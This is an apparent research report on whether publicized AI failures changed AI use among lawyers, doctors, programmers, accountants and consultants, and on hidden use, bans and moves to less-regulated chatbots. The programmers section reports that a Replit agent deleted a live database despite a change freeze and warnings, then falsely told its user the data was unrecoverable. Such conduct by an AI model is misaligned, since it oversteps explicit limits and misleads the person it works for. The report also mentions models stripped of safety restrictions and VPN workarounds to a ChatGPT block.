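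The last row shows new entries separately because the 2026 total includes the earlier cases, which would hide a recent change. The share among new entries is only about two percentage points higher than before, which could be chance. Entries for both groups grew about fivefold in a year.

The mix of people caught could stay the same under almost any change in the mix of users, because each group's count depends on its error rate as well as its number of users. For example, the number of self-represented users could have doubled relative to lawyers while newer chatbots halved self-represented users' error rate relative to lawyers', and the 58% would not have changed.

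The database also omits the people who matter most for this question, the careful users. In an invented example, 100 people use AI for court filings. Eighty check every citation and never file a false one, and the other 20 each file one a year.

| Invented example | Careful users | Careless users | Careful share | False citations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
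| Half the careful users quit | 40 | 20 | 67% | 20 |
| Twenty careless users join | 80 | 40 | 67% | 40 |

If half the careful users quit, the database doesn't change, because none of them were ever in it. The share of users who are careful falls, but it would fall by the same amount if 20 careless people joined and nobody left. A lower share is therefore not evidence that a scandal drove careful people away. Cheap tools can lower it by attracting people who couldn't afford or find a lawyer.

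The two cases differ in the number of careful users, and the available evidence fits new users arriving better than careful users leaving. Reported AI use rose between 2023 and 2024 for every firm size in the Bar Association's table. Lawyers also kept filing federal cases, with the number roughly flat in Shah and Levy's data and down about 3% in Cohen-Sasson's. But surveys of use don't separate careful lawyers from careless ones, so some careful lawyers could have stopped using AI without the surveys showing it.

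Researchers would learn more from following the same lawyers over time than from counting sanctions again. Shah and Levy plan to track individual lawyers' activity through court records. If they also ran each lawyer's filings through the detector, they could see whether lawyers whose briefs contained AI text but no false citations stopped using AI after a colleague or a nearby firm was sanctioned.

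## Checking other professions: doctors, programmers, accountants and consultants

Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for invented citations, but AI errors in other professions can go unnoticed for longer or do more damage, so news of them might affect use differently. Repeated surveys in medicine and programming show that use of AI kept rising after well-known failures, as it did in law, but worry about AI did not always rise with it.

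### Doctors

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) compares answers from American doctors in three surveys, the latest in January and February 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for at least one task in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Say AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| Are more excited than concerned about AI | 30% | 35% | 37% |

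The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% of doctors used AI in 2026, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2026 survey also listed 17 possible tasks instead of 15, which gave doctors more chances to count as users. The longer list probably explains only a little of the rise from 48% to 72%.

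During this period, in October 2024, news outlets widely reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, sometimes added sentences nobody had spoken. Some hospitals were using products built on Whisper to record consultations and draft doctors' notes. One of these products erased the original audio, so nobody could check the notes against it. An invented sentence is harder to spot than a false citation, and an invented drug in a patient's notes could do more harm.

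If the story put doctors off, their use of AI for writing up visits should have grown more slowly than their use of it for other tasks. The association reports figures for the seven most common tasks.

| Task | 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | +26 |
| Summarizing patients' charts | 12% | 28% | +16 |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% | +10 |
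| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | +10 |
| Documenting visits, charts and billing codes | 21% | 28% | +7 |
| Translation | 14% | 18% | +4 |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% | +5 |

The share of doctors using AI to document visits rose seven points, compared with an average of 12 for the other six tasks. I doubt that Whisper explains the gap, since use for translation and diagnosis rose even less. More than half of doctors were enthusiastic about AI for documentation, about twice the share using it, so many nonusers may have lacked access to a suitable tool.

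The 2026 survey may also have come too soon. The large fall in scans began more than two years after the first reports of CT overdoses, but this survey took place only 15 months after the Whisper story.

Doctors have grown more optimistic about AI while lawyers have grown more worried, but the surveys asked different questions. LexisNexis asked British lawyers about inaccurate or fabricated information. The American Medical Association asked doctors about their overall feelings, and doctors can be excited about AI while still worrying about errors. In 2026, 40% of doctors were equally excited and concerned, and doctors ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory changes that would make them trust AI more.

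### Programmers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. This table combines results from its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | No comparable figure |
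| Have a favorable view of AI tools | Not shown | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Have an unfavorable view of AI tools | Not shown | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Distrust the accuracy of AI output | Not shown | 31% | 46% | Question changed |

The best-known failure of an AI coding tool came in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit, a service that builds applications from plain-language descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's AI agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr. The agent then wrote, falsely, that Lemkin could not recover the data.

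Distrust of AI had already risen before the deletion. Programmers answered the 2025 survey in May and June, but the results came out after the incident. *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (The Letter Two, 2025) covered them on July 29, eleven days after Lemkin posted about it. Anyone who went by publication dates could have mistakenly blamed Replit's failure for the rise in distrust.

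Programmers' own experience is a more likely cause. Stack Overflow attributes the less favorable views among people learning to code to their encounters with inaccurate, incomplete or confusing output. Programmers' views hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, a period that included the deletion. Use of AI agents, the kind of product that had failed, rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026.

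Stack Overflow also says that 87% of programmers had some trust in AI output in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the available answers had changed. The 87% includes the 48% of programmers who trust AI when they can easily verify its output and the 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Some of them might have said a year earlier that they distrusted its accuracy. If we count only the 23% who trusted it for many tasks, trust fell.

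The mix of respondents changed too. The survey had about 49,000 responses in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026, and the share who worked alone rose from 4% to 10%. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of people visit the site less for simple questions, now that chatbots can answer them. If the heaviest AI users have stopped visiting the site, its survey will miss some of them.

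People learning to code differ most clearly from the other groups. From 2024 to 2025, their AI use rose 10 points, from 63% to 73%, compared with 17 points among all respondents. Favorable views among learners fell from 72% to 53%. Bad experiences may deter newcomers more than established users, as the MMR scare seems to have done. But some schools also restrict AI, and learners may have had fewer tasks they needed it for.

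Programmers also seem to limit what they let AI do. In 2026, 67% used it to generate code in areas they knew and 61% to fix bugs, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Keeping the agent away from the live database would have prevented Lemkin's loss. But programmers were protecting live systems from untested changes long before they had AI, so their caution shouldn't be attributed to Replit's failure.

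### The customer who stayed with Replit

Right after the deletion, Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund. Within 72 hours, Masad announced changes that would separate test databases from live ones, make lost data easier to restore, and let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

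Lemkin had in fact recovered his data. He told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge the agent's message instead of believing it. SaaStr advised businesses to use tools like Replit for prototypes and less important applications, and to keep developing critical systems the traditional way.

Yet by late 2025 he had used Replit to build more than ten live applications, with over 750,000 uses between them, according to SaaStr (2025). He presented these results at Replit, so he may have had reason to emphasize his success. Still, he was relying on the product for his own business. A researcher who recorded only his first reaction would have counted him as a user who left.

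Replit's revenue shows no sign that other customers left in large numbers.

| Date | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| June 2025, before the deletion | $100 million |
| Later funding round | $150 million |
| End of 2025 | $300 million |
| April 2026 | $525 million |

The first two figures come from TechCrunch's *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue*, and the others are estimates by the research firm Sacra, published in *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026). Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. It can rise while customers leave if those who stay spend more, and Replit might have grown faster without the bad publicity. But Asplund describes a continuing shift from students and serious amateurs to large companies, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the failure had mainly frightened cautious organizations.

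### Accountants and finance staff

Accounting has had no AI error as well known as the Replit deletion, perhaps partly because few outsiders see accounting errors. The colleagues who receive a flawed budget forecast, for example, have little reason to publicize the mistake.

Executives know about some of these errors. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports a survey in which 84% of executives trusted AI's accuracy and 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. Those figures add up to 110%, so if all the executives answered both questions, at least 10% gave both answers. Learning of a failure in their own company did not end this group's trust in AI, though it may have reduced it.

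Like the count of court cases, the 26% is not an error rate, because a company that audits AI output carefully may report more errors than one that rarely checks.

Finance staff sound far more doubtful than those executives. Two accounting bodies, ACCA and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand, surveyed 1,600 finance professionals for a July 2026 report. ANI's *93% of Finance Professionals Question AI Insights* (2026) reports that 93% were concerned about whether they could rely on and verify AI output. Both results can be right, because an executive may believe that AI is usually accurate while an accountant needs evidence for each figure before signing off on it.

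Despite their concern, 41% of the finance professionals were training themselves to use AI, though 72% had only basic generative AI skills or none. In Thomson Reuters' March and April 2026 survey of 1,816 professionals in law, accounting, tax and related fields, 74% used AI tools every week. These surveys show that professionals can doubt AI and still use it regularly, but they give no earlier figures for comparison, so they can't show how doubt or use changed after a failure.

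Headlines about "AI failures" can also mislead. Human Resources Director's *Nearly 1 in 4 professionals may quit over AI failures* (2026), which reports the Thomson Reuters survey, is about employers failing to make good use of AI. The professionals considering leaving wanted more from AI at work. Nearly a third of current users would turn down a job that did not offer professional AI tools, compared with 12% of people without access to them.

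### Consultants

In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund the final installment of a contract worth about A$440,000. It had written a report for the federal employment department on the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the department published the report.

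Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model and kept the original recommendations. The department published this version. It is harder to establish whether other public clients moved their work to other firms, because clients rarely explain why they change advisers.

In the same week as the refund, Deloitte announced plans to make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. It must have begun negotiating that deal before the refund became news, so the announcement shows only that the scandal did not make Deloitte cancel its plans. Without a repeated survey of consultants, nobody can say whether individual Deloitte staff became more careful or stopped using AI for research.

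In November 2025, Canadian journalists found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador. The province had released the plan in May, before Rudge found the Australian errors, so the false citations don't show that the firm failed to learn from Australia. To judge whether a scandal changed behavior, researchers need to know when people did the work as well as when the errors came out.

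### What differs between the professions

The table compares the professions on three features that might affect how they respond to a failure. It describes typical cases, and individual workplaces vary.

| Profession | Who bears most of the harm | How errors usually come to light | Who decides on AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Clients, and lawyers whom courts punish | Opponents and judges check filings | Firms for paid tools, individuals for chatbots |
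| Doctors | Patients | Staff notice, or a patient's treatment goes wrong | Mostly hospitals and practices |
| Programmers | Employers and their customers | Tests fail or software breaks | Employers and individuals |
| Finance staff | Employers and investors | Reviews and internal audits | Mostly employers |
| Consultants | Clients and people affected by their advice | Clients or outside readers check reports | Mostly firms |

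The effort needed to check AI output seems to be a better explanation of where people use AI than their profession is. A programmer can often run generated code and see within a minute whether it works, so she can distrust a tool and still save time with it. Doctors' use grew fastest for research summaries, which they can compare with the original papers, and slowly for diagnosis, where a mistake may not show until the patient gets worse. These differences may also reflect which products were available.

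AI is also harder to give up when it is useful. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, about a third of daily AI users spent at least four hours a day with it, so quitting over a story about another company's database would be a large change to how they work.

The person who worries about a tool may not be the one who decides whether to use it. In the American Medical Association's survey, 55% of doctors wanted to be consulted on AI adoption and another 30% wanted to be responsible for it. A hospital that doesn't consult its doctors may require them to keep using software they fear, or drop it for all of them because a manager fears it. Surveys of individual professionals could therefore miss early signs that an organization is abandoning a tool.

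### Failures that ended a product

Some failures have ended the use of a particular system. In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down a chatbot called Tessa after users reported that it had given them advice on losing weight. Such advice was dangerous for people with eating disorders, and the charity could switch the chatbot off at once. Professionals elsewhere had no reason to give up their own tools over Tessa's failure.

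The robotaxi company Cruise is a larger example. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. As in *Mata v. Avianca*, the response to the failure made its consequences worse. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis.

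The accident was one of several reasons General Motors ended the Cruise program. The company had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and it cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. Without the accident, it might have funded Cruise for longer or closed the business anyway. But the suspension took Cruise off the streets while it was trying to grow, which made those costs harder to justify.

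Even then, neither General Motors nor robotaxi passengers gave up on self-driving technology. General Motors shifted to driver-assistance systems for private cars. Waymo, a competitor that still had its permits, grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 150,000 that October. Someone looking only at Cruise's records would conclude that a publicized failure had cut use to zero, even though total robotaxi rides were growing rapidly.

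## Finding use that people hide from employers and regulators

If reported AI use falls after a publicized failure, some people may have stopped using AI and others may have stopped telling anyone. These are hard to tell apart because nobody has a record of every question that employees ask a chatbot on their own phones, the way a robotaxi company has a record of every ride.

Writers on "shadow AI" often treat three different situations as one. In unapproved use, an employee uses a chatbot at a company that has no AI policy, so she breaks no rule and may talk about it openly. In banned use, she uses a tool her company prohibits. In concealed use, the company allows the tool, but she doesn't mention using it because she fears looking lazy or incompetent.

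A scandal could lead employees to hide their AI use by prompting their company to impose a ban that they then break, or by making them embarrassed to admit to use that their employer permits. It can't have had this effect if the ban or embarrassment had another cause, or if there was never a rule and nobody is hiding anything.

Unapproved use is very common. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 9,800 employees in Germany in the second half of 2024, with funding from the federal labor ministry. Of these employees, 64% used AI tools at work, but only around a third of those users said their employer had introduced the tool they used most. Surveys of German workplaces find that only 10% to 25% use AI. The gap may reflect secrecy, or managers may simply not count tools that employees found for themselves.

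### What the workplace surveys asked

Many of the figures on hidden use come from companies that sell a remedy for it, and high figures help their sales. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) recommends steering employees toward "proven platforms" and presents a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT operations. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes a survey by Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services. EMARKETER's *AI at work* includes results from Ivanti, which sells software for managing and securing office devices.

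The survey in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) is more independent. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne designed and ran it, though the consulting firm KPMG helped pay for it.

| Survey | Respondents | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty, April 2026 | 1,250 office workers outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Has used AI tools at work while believing company policy did not permit it | 66% |
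| Lenovo, December 2025–January 2026 | 6,000 employees of organizations with at least 1,000 workers | Uses AI outside the IT department's oversight | One-fifth to one-third |
| Ivanti, 2025 | Office workers in six countries | Keeps AI use secret from the employer | 32% of AI users |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | Employees who use AI, from a sample of 48,000 people in 47 countries | Has used AI in ways that break the employer's policies | 44% |
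| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | The same employees | Has avoided revealing AI use at work | 61% |

PagerDuty's question covers any banned use a person has ever made of AI, including a single query before the company approved the tool. Janke also describes the 66% both as a share of all office professionals and as a share of those who have used AI. If the second description is correct and a tenth of the respondents had never used AI, the share of the whole sample would be 59%.

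Much of this use did not stay hidden for long. Among employees who had used AI outside company policy, 53% received informal feedback and 48% faced formal consequences such as a warning. A better measure of secrecy is PagerDuty's question about whether people would rather disclose their use or stay quiet to avoid hearing that it wasn't allowed. In response, 39% preferred to stay quiet.

Lenovo's figure may be mostly unapproved use, since 22% of AI users in its survey said their employer provided no AI tools. The Melbourne figures count anyone who answered "rarely" or more often, and only 42% of employees avoided revealing their AI use at least sometimes. More than half (56%) had used AI without knowing whether it was allowed, so they shouldn't all be counted as defying a rule.

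In the Melbourne study, 67% of AI users whose employers had banned generative AI had put company information or copyrighted material into public tools, compared with 33% of those whose employers had no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. A ban could still reduce the total number of people who upload such material, because the percentages cover only AI users and the most obedient employees may stop using AI when it is banned. Suppose that 60 of 100 employees use AI at a company without a policy, and 15 of 100 do at a company with a ban. At the study's rates, about 20 people would upload material at the first company and 10 at the second. Companies with a known problem may also be more likely to impose a ban, which could explain some of the difference between the two percentages.

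The reasons people give for hiding their use have little to do with news stories. In PagerDuty's survey, 33% of those who used AI for work said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 30% because of restrictive policies or fear of their peers' judgment. Among the people in Ivanti's survey who kept their use secret, 36% liked having a "secret advantage," 27% didn't want others to question their abilities, and 24% cited negative public perception of AI. Publicized failures could plausibly contribute to that last reason, but only about 8% of AI users gave it (24% of the 32% who kept their use secret), and the public also dislikes AI for reasons other than its errors.

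Secrecy was also common before the best-known scandals. In February 2023, months before newspapers reported the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, the professional network Fishbowl surveyed 5,067 people who used AI at work. According to *The employees secretly using AI at work* (2023), 68% did not tell their bosses. Fishbowl's users may not be typical, and people may not mention their AI use without meaning to hide it, so the survey doesn't show that secrecy has halved since then. Still, this early figure was as high as those from 2025 and 2026, which makes it harder to attribute the later figures to scandals.

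### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT offers better evidence of what people do when they lose access to a tool. The Italian data protection authority announced the block on March 31, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The dispute was over privacy, not wrong answers. The authority lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

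In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tested whether the block affected programmers. They compared Italian users of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria and France. They applied difference-in-differences to daily records for more than 8,000 people and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

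That estimate comes from one narrow measure, whether a user published a "release", which is a finished version of a program that others can download. On a typical day, only 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organization published one, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of the same users' activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organization.

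The economists later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). The new paper covers more than 36,000 GitHub users, adds Spain to the comparison group, and compares the four working days starting March 27 with the four starting April 3. It found no significant effect on total output, but the effects differed by experience.

Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. The share who produced something on a given day rose by about two percentage points from a base of 23% to 25%, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced users' overall output did not change, but their chance of closing an "issue" (a report of a bug or other task) on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points from 2.0%.

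Some of these effects are uncertain, because testing many outcomes tends to produce a few that look significant by chance. The rise in accepted changes among less experienced users was still clear after a correction for this. Their rise in activity passed a lenient 10% threshold on only one of three measures, and the experienced users' loss on routine tasks narrowly missed that threshold. The evidence does not support the claim that the block halved output, and the block seems to have raised output among less experienced users.

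The evidence that people got around the block still holds, because both versions report the same estimates. This analysis had only one affected country and few days of data, so Kreitmeir and Raschky used a synthetic control, a statistical stand-in for Italy. They used the weeks before the block to estimate how Italy's figures moved with those of other European Union countries, then projected what Italy's figures would have been that April without the block.

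They first looked at Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the block, search interest in Italy was 52 points above the stand-in's on a 0-to-100 scale. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week.

They also counted users of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed, but use of "bridges," unlisted entry points that are harder to block, was about 9% higher than expected over the week.

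Searches for VPNs might fade because people had found one or because they had lost interest. The lasting rise in Tor bridges fits the first explanation better. But neither measure counts people using ChatGPT, so the study can't be used to estimate how many Italians evaded the block or how many did so for work. Many organizations prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices, so much of the evasion probably happened on personal ones.

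The Italian case probably overstates how hard people would try to keep using a tool after a scandal about its errors. The privacy dispute gave Italian programmers no new reason to doubt ChatGPT's answers, whereas a lawyer who has just read about invented citations may be less eager to get around a ban. But the case could also understate evasion, since an employee can get around most company bans by using a personal phone.

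### How long company bans lasted

Samsung imposed one of the best-known company bans in May 2023. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), it had discovered that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* that the company warned staff in an internal memo that they could be fired for misuse. As in Italy, the concern was where the data went rather than the accuracy of the answers.

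Samsung's consumer devices division reversed course on June 12, 2026, and began allowing ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Inven Global's *Samsung Electronics Officially Approves Use of External Generative AI Tools*. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all of the company's employees in Korea, and that division's employees worldwide, would get the business version of ChatGPT. AI News notes that this version has controls over data and access, which address the original worry.

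Other companies seem to have eased their restrictions sooner. Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025) reported that "the blanket bans are gone, but the stigma remains." That was a slight exaggeration, since 6% of employees in the Melbourne survey said their organization banned generative AI, and Samsung had not yet fully lifted its restrictions.

Samsung's experience fits the pattern of earlier technology scares, in which institutions took longer than individuals to reverse a decision. An official ban is also poor evidence that people stopped using a technology. Nobody outside Samsung knows how many of its employees used chatbots on their phones during those three years, and some may have done so before the first recorded use in 2026.

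### The penalty for admitting AI use

Several experiments suggest that people have good reason to hide their AI use even when their employer allows it. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, had 961 American knowledge workers judge identical writing. Those who learned that a colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague, and they also rated the colleague as lazier and less principled. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes a similar test in which 1,026 engineers rated the same code after reading that another engineer had written it with or without AI.

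*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment on consultants' use of ChatGPT in legal, audit and advisory work. According to Workplace Insight's *People who hide their use of AI*, the 130 managers in the experiment rated content made with ChatGPT more highly but often undervalued the effort behind it. This suggests that consultants who don't disclose their use of ChatGPT can get credit for better work without losing credit for the effort.

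Most of these penalties are for seeming lazy or making too little effort, and would exist even if AI never made a mistake. The best testimony that failures add to them is the interview remark quoted earlier, in which a legal specialist blamed improper uses for making ChatGPT "a little shameful." None of the experiments tested whether evaluators who had just read about an AI failure judged a colleague more harshly. Researchers could easily test this by first showing half the evaluators a news story about a failure.

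The penalty may also shrink as more people use AI. Axios describes a Duke University study in which people who used AI more often were less likely to think a job candidate was lazy for using it. If the penalty does shrink, that could offset some of the embarrassment a scandal adds to using AI.

### Asking without making anyone confess

A simple survey question works only if people answer it honestly. According to *Underreporting of AI use*, estimates of how many people use AI can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. Alex Imas told Chicago Booth Review that students in the study typically said their peers used AI four to five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one day.

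A list experiment asks people about their own behavior, which avoids relying on guesses about others that may be wrong. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group gets a list of three harmless statements, such as "I worked from home this week," and the other gets the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used AI against company policy." Each person reports only how many statements are true, so nobody admits to anything in particular. If the average count is 1.20 in the first group and 1.35 in the second, about 15% of people have used AI against policy.

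According to *Hidden Topics* (2026), this method assumes that the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the others and that people report the total truthfully. It will still miss anyone frightened enough to leave the sensitive statement out of their count.

How much AI use people hide varies with what they have to admit. Nguyen and Goto, in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment that put the share of Vietnamese undergraduates who had cheated with AI at almost three times the share found by direct questions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared what paid research participants on the platform Prolific said with what they had done, and found a much smaller difference.

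| Method | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 504 workers | 11% had ever used AI to help with a study |
| List experiment | 1,996 workers | 14% had |
| ChatGPT histories that workers donated | 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly | 68% had |
| The same histories | 712,930 completed studies | AI helped with 1% |

The three-point difference between the direct question and the list experiment could be due to chance. Both differ much more from the chat histories, though the groups aren't the same. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study and nobody else had, the figure for all surveyed workers would be 43%, at least three times what people reported.

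Lying is only one explanation. The histories cover more than three years, and a worker might forget asking ChatGPT a single question during one study out of hundreds. A list experiment doesn't correct for forgetting, though it can protect people from embarrassment. An AI model also classified which chats had helped with a study, and the average worker had completed about 1,750 studies, so even rare mistakes by the model could add people to the 68%.

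The last two rows of the table matter for judging a scandal's effect. People who quit using AI would still have to answer yes to "Have you ever used AI?", so that question can't show how many quit. The share of recent work done with AI can fall when people quit, and it also shows whether a few people account for most of the use. On Prolific, 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted studies.

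### Looking for traces

Employers can also check network logs, which record connections from office computers to chatbot websites. These logs show what people did rather than what they say they did, but they don't cover personal phones. After a ban, connections will fall whether employees stop using chatbots or switch to their phones. TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* reports that some workers use AI on personal devices to avoid leaving a trace.

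Researchers who run online experiments can check for pasted text. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) combined a paste detector with questions that gave participants a financial incentive to reveal their ChatGPT use. Participants used ChatGPT less when a person would assess their work than when an AI would. The same paper cites an estimate that about 30% of participants used AI on a text-summarizing task, compared with 1% across Prolific studies of all kinds. An estimate from one task is therefore a poor guide to AI use across a whole job.

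Software that detects AI-written text, like the tool Shah and Levy ran on court complaints, can work on documents from years ago. But Sehgal and colleagues note that detection tools disagree markedly with one another. About half of the AI-assisted studies that Sehgal's team found involved ratings or multiple-choice answers, which contain no prose to test.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
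|---|---|---|
| Confidential survey | Use that people hide only from their boss | Use they won't admit to anyone, or have forgotten |
| List experiment | Use that people are embarrassed to admit | Forgotten use, and which individuals are users |
| Network logs | Connections from work devices | Personal phones |
| Text detection | AI prose in old and new documents | Rewritten text, research and advice |
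| Donated chat histories | Actual use, with dates | People who refuse to share, and other AI tools |

### The missing before-and-after comparison

To show that a publicized failure led people to hide their AI use, researchers would need to measure hidden use in the same way before and after the failure, ideally in an unaffected group too. Few studies do this. Most of the workplace surveys above were conducted only once, and the Italian study followed people through a block rather than a news story about errors.

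Repeating a list experiment would help only with a very large sample. The Prolific study had almost 2,000 people and a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. A repeat of the same size after a scandal could reliably detect only a change of more than about six points, so a rise in hidden use from 14% to 19% would probably look like chance.

Chat histories and documents are more promising because they already exist for the period before a scandal. Suppose a firm's confidential surveys showed AI use falling from 60% to 50% after a colleague's suspension, but AI-written text remained as common in its lawyers' drafts as before. That would suggest lawyers had stopped admitting their use. If both fell, lawyers might have given up AI or started rewriting its output to disguise it. Network logs from the same months could help distinguish the two, except for lawyers who had switched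 to using AI on their phones.

Hidden use also complicates the surveys of lawyers since 2023, which show a steep rise in reported use. If many lawyers hid their use from pollsters in 2023 and fewer did by 2026, part of that rise came from existing users who had become willing to admit it, and actual use started higher and grew more slowly than the surveys indicate. If a scandal made lawyers more secretive, actual use grew faster than reported. Growing openness is more likely because approved tools have spread steadily, but nobody has measured lawyers' secrecy often enough to be sure.

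## Tracing moves to less-regulated products

An employee who stops using her company's chatbot may have moved to a product with weaker safeguards instead of quitting AI or hiding her use. To show that a publicized failure caused such displacement, an investigator needs evidence of four things:

1. People left the first product.
2. The same people started using a second product.
3. The second product has weaker safeguards or less oversight.
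4. The failure, or someone's response to it, caused the move.

Researchers could trace moves between vaccines during the MMR scare because they knew which parents had refused the combined vaccine and which of those had bought single ones. Most figures on AI are totals for each product, so researchers can't tell from them whether the people who left one product are the people who joined another.

The clearest AI cases involve consumers, many of them teenagers who chat with fictional characters. Professionals can switch chatbots just as easily and may also resent losing a tool they rely on. But a lawyer wants accuracy and confidentiality, so she has less reason to pick a product because it lacks safeguards, and her firm decides which tools it pays for. The consumer cases are therefore more useful for understanding how people move to less-regulated products than for estimating how often professionals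 would do so.

### Character.AI's ban on teenagers

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters that other users created. Several families have sued the company, including a Florida mother who said her 14-year-old son took his own life after becoming obsessed with its chatbots. In October 2025 the company announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat, and the ban took effect on November 25, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

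According to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, chief executive Karandeep Anand said that less than 10% of the company's roughly 20 million monthly users reported being under 18. That is fewer than two million people, plus an unknown number of children who had lied about their age. Under-18 users didn't have to leave the app, because the company planned to let them make videos and stories with its characters. SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) reported Anand's figure slightly differently, saying that about 10% of users would leave.

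The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives to Character.AI, and small developers recruiting them there. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, said that people were leaving Character.AI and that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were aged 16 to 25.

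These small sites had weak safeguards, and many asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, could read every conversation on it, though the site told users their chats were encrypted. Minh Luong's OpenCharacter let users connect AI models that other people had stripped of their safety restrictions. Character.AI had more staff and stronger age checks than the small sites, but it also had lapses. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) reported a chatbot there whose description called it a "pedophile," and the chatbot was still online several months later.

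Regulators can sometimes cut off access to a less-regulated product. When eSafety asked companion services how they protected children, Chub AI blocked Australian users instead of adding safeguards. Some may have got around the block, as Italians apparently did when they lost access to ChatGPT.

### How many teenagers moved

Luong told the Bureau that OpenCharacter had 100,000 users, and Campo's site had nearly 400. Even if all of them were teenagers whom Character.AI had banned, they would be about 5% of two million. Many probably weren't, since adults had reasons to leave Character.AI too. Luong said his first users came "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities, but OpenCharacter collected no data on age.

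Some of those reasons predate the ban. Kieserman and colleagues analyzed Reddit posts written up to December 2024, about ten months before the announcement, and found that many users already thought the role-play was not sexual or violent enough. *Technically Love* (2026) quotes a user who complained that the filter blocked even comforting messages and then asked for a good alternative.

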